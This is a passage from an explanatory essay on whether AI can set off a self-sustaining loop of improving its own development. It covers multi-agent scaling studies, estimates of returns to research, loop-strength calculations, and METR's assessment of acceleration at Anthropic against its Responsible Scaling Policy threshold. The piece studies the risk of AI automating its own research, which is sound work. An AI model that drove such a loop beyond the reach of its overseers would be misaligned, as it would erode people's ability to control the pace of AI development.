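The case for a software explosion also depends on large numbers of AI researchers being useful. According to Naam, the GovAI paper assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate was that doubling the number of researchers makes it improve only 1.23 times as fast. Naam thinks the experimental evidence is more discouraging than either figure.

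Naam distinguishes between solving problems faster and solving harder problems. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can finish sooner by dividing up the work. But he says the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that a team's ability to solve harder problems rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. Going from 10 agents to 100 would then help no more than going from 1 to 10. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep producing them.

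Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the gain came from going from 1 agent to 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Teams of AI agents can also do worse than a single agent. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments that gave single agents and teams the same token budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse. When a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more agents helped little or made results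 worse. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports that on reasoning problems, a single agent given as much compute as a team usually did at least as well, though teams did better when the researchers deliberately garbled the text.

In another experiment, each agent saw a small piece of a flag, and the group had to identify the country. Accuracy fell when groups grew beyond about 16 agents, according to Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds*. In an informal Minecraft test, 50 agents were asked to build a thriving civilization. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four of them spent 11 minutes appointing someone to fertilize a single block of wheat.

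Some of these results may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many teams of agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that developers would start training models to cooperate. OpenAI now does this, and in September 2026 it announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

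That is weaker evidence for large teams than it sounds. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and OpenAI hadn't tried it with 1,000. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to teamwork. A September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, is better evidence against Naam. According to Understanding AI, its teams of agents beat single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and only a team could finish one of the tasks.

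Speed alone might also keep the loop going, since faster experiments would produce a smarter model sooner. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If that held at larger scales, a team with 100 times as many agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast. Brown doesn't expect agent teams to speed up AI research a hundredfold soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold gain.

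Better ways of organizing agents could raise these numbers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the pace of research is limited by either the supply of researchers and other inputs or the technology for using many of them at once, whichever is scarcer. The software company Cursor has had to develop some of this technology. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor's agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in another programming language from an 835-page manual. The agents saved up to 1,000 changes to the code a second, too many for Git, the standard tool for tracking such changes, so Cursor wrote its own. It also had to stop agents from unknowingly building the same part twice.

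Every version of the new system passed the whole test suite, whereas Cursor's previous system got stuck on conflicting changes. So the number of agents that can usefully work together isn't fixed. But the SQLite agents worked from a manual that specified what to build, and no such manual exists for building a better AI.

### Waiting for results

Eth and Davidson consider two main obstacles to a software explosion: limited compute for running experiments in parallel, and the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. More chips can help with both, but they don't always produce a result sooner. If choosing the next experiment depends on the result of the last one, a laboratory with twice the chips still has to wait for that result.

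A laboratory can use better software to shorten its training runs. Suppose efficiency doubles each round while the stock of chips stays the same. The laboratory could train a model of the same quality in half the time, or a better model in the same time. It could also split the gain, making each run 29% shorter than the last while using the equivalent of 41% more compute. If the first run took three months and this pattern continued forever, the infinite series of runs would take a little over ten months in total.

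Real training runs can't keep getting shorter like this, which rules out a singularity in the strict sense, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows. But even if each round had a minimum length, progress would continue and could still be fast. If every round took three months and made AI ten times better, AI would be 10,000 times better after a year.

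## How fast do the returns to AI research diminish?

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it by comparing how fast AI software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The method follows from the growth equation. Once the equation allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, it reads

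growth rate of A = δ · R^p · A^(−β)

Suppose efficiency has grown at a steady rate for years. Then the push from extra research must have cancelled the drag from harder ideas, which happens only if p times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Since r is p/β,

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both rates are in natural logs, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, and doubling every year is a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69.

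*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures that go into this formula. One measure of efficiency is the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper's own calculation uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year for language models in general.

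Research effort is harder to measure because it combines people and experiments. The usual solution is to weight the growth of each input by its share of the research budget, on the assumption that companies spend their money sensibly. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Suppose salaries take a third of the budget, roughly their share of the cost of training a model in one estimate, and compute for experiments takes the rest. If staff doubles each year, research effort grows by

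1/3 · ln 2 + 2/3 · ln 3.3 ≈ 1.03

and r is 1.10/1.03, or about 1.07. If staff triples instead, effort grows by about 1.16 and r is about 0.95. Uncertainty about hiring is therefore enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Cunningham and colleagues round both growth rates to a yearly tripling, which makes r exactly 1.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of r for different kinds of software fell on both sides of 1, and Eth and Davidson examined the question for AI in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite both as evidence that software progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed and AI gave them no extra help. Such a slowdown would mean that β is positive, as Bloom and colleagues found in other industries, but r could still be above 1.

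The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2026. They found that AI progress had sped up but each step had required more research spending than the last, and their own model of RSI suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Again, this is evidence that β is positive, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

### The strength of the whole loop

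Even a reliable value of r wouldn't settle the matter for today's AI. In the simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles research effort. At present people still do much of the work, and a better model may add only a little to what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three factors:

loop strength = r × research effort gained from more capable AI × capability gained from more efficient software

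If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In Epoch's data, doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With an r of 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

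One estimate of how much each point has raised productivity uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in 2025, studies gave conflicting results on whether AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold and gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

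Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains were spread over the same 16 points, each point would be worth only 2% to 4%, and the loop strength would be between 0.14 and 0.28. Research also needs experiments, so making engineers faster at their own tasks raises research output by less, which is a further reason to adjust downwards.

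But 9% is an average, and the value of a point seems to be rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this happened, but they expect the value of a point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

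Progress can continue even if the loop strength is below 1. If r is 1, no work is duplicated, and staff and chips don't grow, a loop strength of 0.56 would make each doubling of efficiency take about 35% longer than the one before. Without any help from AI, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. In practice, companies keep hiring and buying chips, so the slowdown might never appear.

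In a METR (2026) research note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### A second route to the same number

Surveys of engineers are a poor guide to how much AI adds to research, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from how a company spends its money. If the company spends well, the last dollar it spends on running AI brings as much progress as the last dollar it spends on anything else. So if a tenth of its research budget goes on running AI, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by about 0.1%.

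We also need to know how much AI labour a more capable model is worth. Estimates from a 2023 Epoch AI study imply that one extra ECI point is as useful as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old model. Combining this with an r of 1 gives the following loop strengths.

| Share of research budget spent on running AI | Loop strength, low estimate | Loop strength, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
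| 50% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

On these figures, the loop can't sustain itself until AI takes up more than half the research budget, and on the low estimate it falls just short at any share. The last row is a limiting case because it leaves no money for experiments. If a fully automated laboratory spent half its budget on experiments, the second row would apply, and the loop's value would be just below 1 even on the high estimate.

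I wouldn't put much weight on the exact values, and neither do the people who supplied them.

No company publishes how much of its research budget it spends on running AI. The value of an extra point comes from dividing the results of two studies, which used different tasks and older models. Treating a better model as more copies of a weaker one may also be a mistake, as Tadepalli's objection about first-year students suggests. If some research needs a level of ability that no number of weaker copies can supply, each extra point is worth more than the table assumes.

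### Five to ten times too weak

The top row of the table is five to ten times too low for the loop to sustain itself. In September 2026, Naam reported a gap of the same size, based on his own calibration. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to do research autonomously eventually. But he argues that even full autonomy wouldn't produce a runaway process, because returns diminish at every step between better AI and the next improvement.

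Part of Naam's evidence is that real AI research is much harder for models than benchmarks suggest. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even when a task would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times as long. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

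These comparisons are better evidence about autonomy than about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. The tasks also differ from those in METR's tests, as Naam acknowledges, and OpenAI's staff may give better models harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

Tokens per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, experiments grew only a tenth as much as tokens. If that ratio held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. A self-improvement loop that depended on more tokens leading to more experiments would be very weak. But the number of experiments doesn't show how large or well chosen they were, and research can progress faster without more of them.

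The assumption that matters most, how much extra research a laboratory gets from better or more plentiful AI, also has the least evidence behind it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls his calibration tentative and says the conclusion should change as the data do. The economist Noah Smith, who published both articles on his blog, was agnostic about the first because it relied on so many assumptions. He also doubted that the answer mattered much in practice, since he expects AI to look godlike by 2040 even without an intelligence explosion.

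Both calculations deal mainly with software. Better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Benjamin Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the software one. He suggests that if a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do the work of an office worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and companies would spend trillions of dollars making more chips.

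Cunningham and colleagues show that loops that run through money add to the software loop, and that only the total has to exceed 1. If chips and data grew in proportion to output, a software loop with a strength of 0.56 would need more than 0.44 from those other loops. They don't yet have the five further estimates needed to calculate the total, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

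### How not to measure diminishing returns

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, concludes that AI research has reached diminishing returns. He compares spending on the research with the best scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement in the best score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

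Test scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains shrink as models approach that limit, even if progress is accelerating. For example, a model that starts at 60% and halves its errors every year would then score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so its yearly gains would be 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. El Louadi's spending figures also have problems, since he combines numbers from several sources that may not have counted the same things.

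He also argues that each improvement should take less human and computing effort as models begin to automate their own development, whereas the effort required has risen. But people did most of the research between 2020 and 2025, and under those conditions the growth equation predicts rising effort whether r is 2 or 0.5. His test would be reasonable if AI had done most of the research. His better evidence is that human teams devised every major change in model design from 2023 to 2025. This suggests that no autonomous loop existed by late 2025, but it doesn't help us estimate how strong one would be.

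### Why estimates fall on both sides of 1

Researchers also disagree about how fast software improves, so uncertainty remains even with tests that have no obvious ceiling. Some published estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others try to cover all of development. The table shows each estimate divided by two possible growth rates for research effort, a yearly doubling and a yearly tripling.

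| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| All of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| All of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 |

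Using a different estimate from the table can reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. If effort triples and engineers' productivity makes the same fourfold gain, the 2026 estimate raises the loop strength from 0.56 to about 1.18, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate for pretraining the largest models lowers it to 0.47. The 2026 estimate relies on uncertain figures for the compute used for recent models, so it isn't clearly the best one, but it covers methods that the pretraining estimates leave out.

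Prices are easier to observe, but they don't isolate the returns to AI research. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's findings that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, while the cost of training the most advanced language models rises about 3.5-fold. Dividing one logarithmic growth rate by the other gives roughly 2. However, prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, and training costs are not the same as research effort. The rate also depends on when the measurement starts, because prices fall by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter two years later.

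The first two rows of the table raise a more awkward possibility. Algorithms seem to have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some discoveries may pay off only when developers have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

where T is training compute. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more compute. Past progress happened while compute was growing rapidly. An r estimated from those years could therefore be above 1 and still be a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

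Research effort is changing too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, the same rate of progress implies a lower r, unless the benefits haven't appeared yet. Even faster progress wouldn't rule out a lower r, because effort may have sped up more. When METR reported in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, some critics replied, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

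Loop strength can also change because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for the first step by a factor of a thousand, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and nearly all further gains have to come from the second step. Cunningham and colleagues expect short spurts of growth like this, because AI should make the fastest progress where results are easy to check. For example, it is much easier to check whether a change reduces the compute needed to run a model than whether a new kind of model is well designed. A researcher could correctly measure a loop strength above 1 during a spurt, and it could fall below 1 again a few months later.

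## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Most estimates of loop strength come from outsiders working with surveys, prices and published benchmark scores. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its internal figures. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed came from AI.

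This is the best evidence so far that a self-improvement loop is having a measurable effect. But outsiders can't check much of it, and it is more useful for judging how strong the loop is now than for predicting at what point it will stop.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, past data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens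 to run them.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The whole interval is well above 1, so the steeper line is unlikely to be due to chance. But the index may not measure the right thing, and METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

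METR gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make a normal pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model changed real work.

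Few people expected a result this large. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have to grow very fast to compensate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most METR staff on the project now accept the figure of about two times, though they still disagree about the evidence.

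### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the other obvious candidates (a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough) may have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

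The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to estimate AI's contribution from weaker evidence.

One source of evidence is the staff's own opinion. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. In a May review of an earlier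 Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to conclusions Anthropic drew from a small staff survey, and pointed out that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research didn't speed up eightfold. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues reject his conclusion.

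Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She starts from a doubled pace and asks how much extra research labour it would take to produce it:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each contributed one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
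2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. Cotra treats the two as equally important and sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in effort takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of it, researchers need still more help to keep up the same pace. Cotra's rough guess is ten times as much labour as they would have without AI.

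She means that it is as if each researcher could now do ten days' work in one. Giving each researcher nine assistants would help less, because the assistants would get in one another's way.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the staff's own estimate of 12. The match isn't strong confirmation, because the polls are weak evidence and her figure depends heavily on σ. If experiments were harder to replace than she assumes, doubling the pace would take much more than ten times the labour, and possibly no amount would be enough. Her first step doesn't depend on σ, however. If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the search for better algorithms by more than that.

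### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the version METR published, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they relied on the removed evidence. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

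Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a detailed account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

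The 1.9-fold figure is the easiest to assess, because METR published the index results and their uncertainty. The 80% figure and the findings about bottlenecks rest mostly on redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. So even someone who trusts METR completely should treat the 80% figure as an expert guess.

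There is some reason to trust METR, since it has contradicted Anthropic, which gave it access. In its May review, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But an official finding of dramatic acceleration would bring forward security measures the company has promised.

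### Why public models show less

Anthropic's own published conclusions had been more cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
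- The cause is plausibly AI doing AI research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that Anthropic published with the model on 22 September, likewise found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

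METR and Anthropic disagree more about the threshold than about the numbers. Anthropic's estimate rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card, and METR's is 1.9. All of these are close enough to 2 that a small revision could change the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

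The 80% figure makes the question even harder to answer. If AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times, a strict reader could say that the acceleration due to AI is less than twofold, while a looser reader could accept that overall progress has roughly doubled and AI is the main cause.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) confirms that data from such models raised METR's figure. METR's analysis includes three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. All three score above the old trend, so they make the line steeper.

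The unreleased models also help to rule out another explanation, that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos models and then carried on at its old speed. Mowshowitz says someone could argue this from the released models alone. A single jump and a lasting change of pace look much the same when only a few models have come out since. He thinks the single-jump explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are on the chart.

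Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, shows no such change in the past year. A September 2026 Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. That rate of about 16 points a year is slightly above the trend but far below double it.

Public progress did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI isn't contributing to AI research, so this earlier acceleration is weak evidence that AI was speeding up its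 own development.

The steady public trend and METR's finding can both be right. The public trend leaves out unreleased models and follows the best model from any company, while AECI growth follows one company. METR acknowledges that Anthropic could have sped up because it had been progressing slowly before, and the frontier as a whole could still have moved at a steady rate. But if the unreleased models are as good as METR's figures suggest, the public trend should steepen when Anthropic or its rivals release models of that quality. If it stayed at 14 points a year through 2027, that would be strong evidence against a lasting, industry-wide acceleration.

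### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic measures AI's part in research more directly, by looking at who does the work. Its R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research and development by how large a part Claude plays. The levels include, in ascending order, Claude collaborating with people, leading the work under human supervision, and working autonomously. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that the share of work Claude leads had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

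Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model may misjudge how much a person contributed to a project. The 26% figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress. It overstates Claude's importance if the work Claude leads is routine and people make the decisions that determine whether a project succeeds, but understates it if Claude's help with the remaining work makes people several times faster.

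Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index has risen fast, but it covers only six months, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described which tasks those might be. It said that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse than people at choosing goals. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

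In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could manage a whole research project. The research questions came from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both of the resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

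Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic's internal models are more capable than the models tested. Authors may also judge a paper too harshly when it answers their own research question differently. But the result fits what Anthropic and METR report. An agent that can do all the engineering is very useful to a researcher who knows what to build, even if it can't yet produce research the researcher would accept.

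Evidence from OpenAI is more discouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied or than *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records, so he doesn't refute METR's finding. But his point does affect how to interpret that finding, because AECI measures the well-specified tasks on which models do best. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks and only slightly faster on others.

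### What a doubled pace shows about the wall

Progress can run at twice its old speed without being anywhere near an explosion. Suppose each unit of progress makes research productive enough to bring another half a unit. That half brings a quarter, the quarter brings an eighth, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress and then stops adding to it. More generally, if staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop with a constant strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). The table shows how strong a loop would have to be to account for different speed-ups.

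| Pace, compared with no help from AI | Loop strength needed to sustain it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.7 times | 0.41 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.90 |

If METR's central figures are right and the pace has settled, the loop at Anthropic has a strength of roughly 0.4. That is between the 0.14 to 0.28 that Cunningham and colleagues' method gives for METR's survey of technical workers and the 0.56 it gives for Anthropic's survey of its engineers. It is higher than Naam's estimate, which would imply a speed-up of only about 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's finding is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the loop has almost no effect, but it doesn't require a strength above 1.

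The pace may not have settled, though. With a constant strength of 0.5, the pace would level off at about twice the old one, whereas with a strength above 1 it would pass through that level and keep climbing. The two cases would look the same when the pace has just doubled, but the next year or two should help to separate them. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen again is slight evidence for a strength above 1.

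Cotra takes seriously the possibility that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, who will keep producing better AI. She says a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Both extrapolations assume that the acceleration compounds, but a single change of pace isn't enough evidence that it does.

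Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of what happens afterwards. On the first, he now expects full automation considerably sooner. On the second, he has moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion. He divides the loop into three stages:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour, so Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
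- **From more labour to more research effort.** AI has raised the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, so the most pessimistic views about that shortage look wrong. A σ of 0.5, for example, would let extra researchers at most double research effort, which is the bottom of the range that Cotra's calculation needs. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always considered the more plausible version of the objection.
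- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from discoveries that turned out to be easier than expected, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Davidson takes this as slight evidence that research effort pays off better than he had thought.

A speed-up at Anthropic would support the case for a self-improvement loop even if AI labour didn't cause it. If progress really is faster for some other reason, Davidson argues, the same research effort must be producing more progress than expected. That would make the third stage stronger, which would help the loop once AI does take over the work. A sceptic could still answer that the easy discoveries were a one-off, or that AECI exaggerates the progress.

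Davidson also worries that some algorithms help only at large scale, which would make a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips weaker than the one METR observed. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the assessment, so METR didn't observe even a small software intelligence explosion.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. The finding also doesn't rule out progress slowing during those 12 months, or a bottleneck appearing in 2028, which is beyond METR's forecast.

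A ceiling on ability would be even harder to detect, because in the growth model a distant ceiling barely affects the first ten doublings of efficiency. If software normally becomes three times as efficient in a year, a year of progress at double speed would make it nine times as efficient, which is only a little over three doublings.

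## Why has nobody shown where the wall is?

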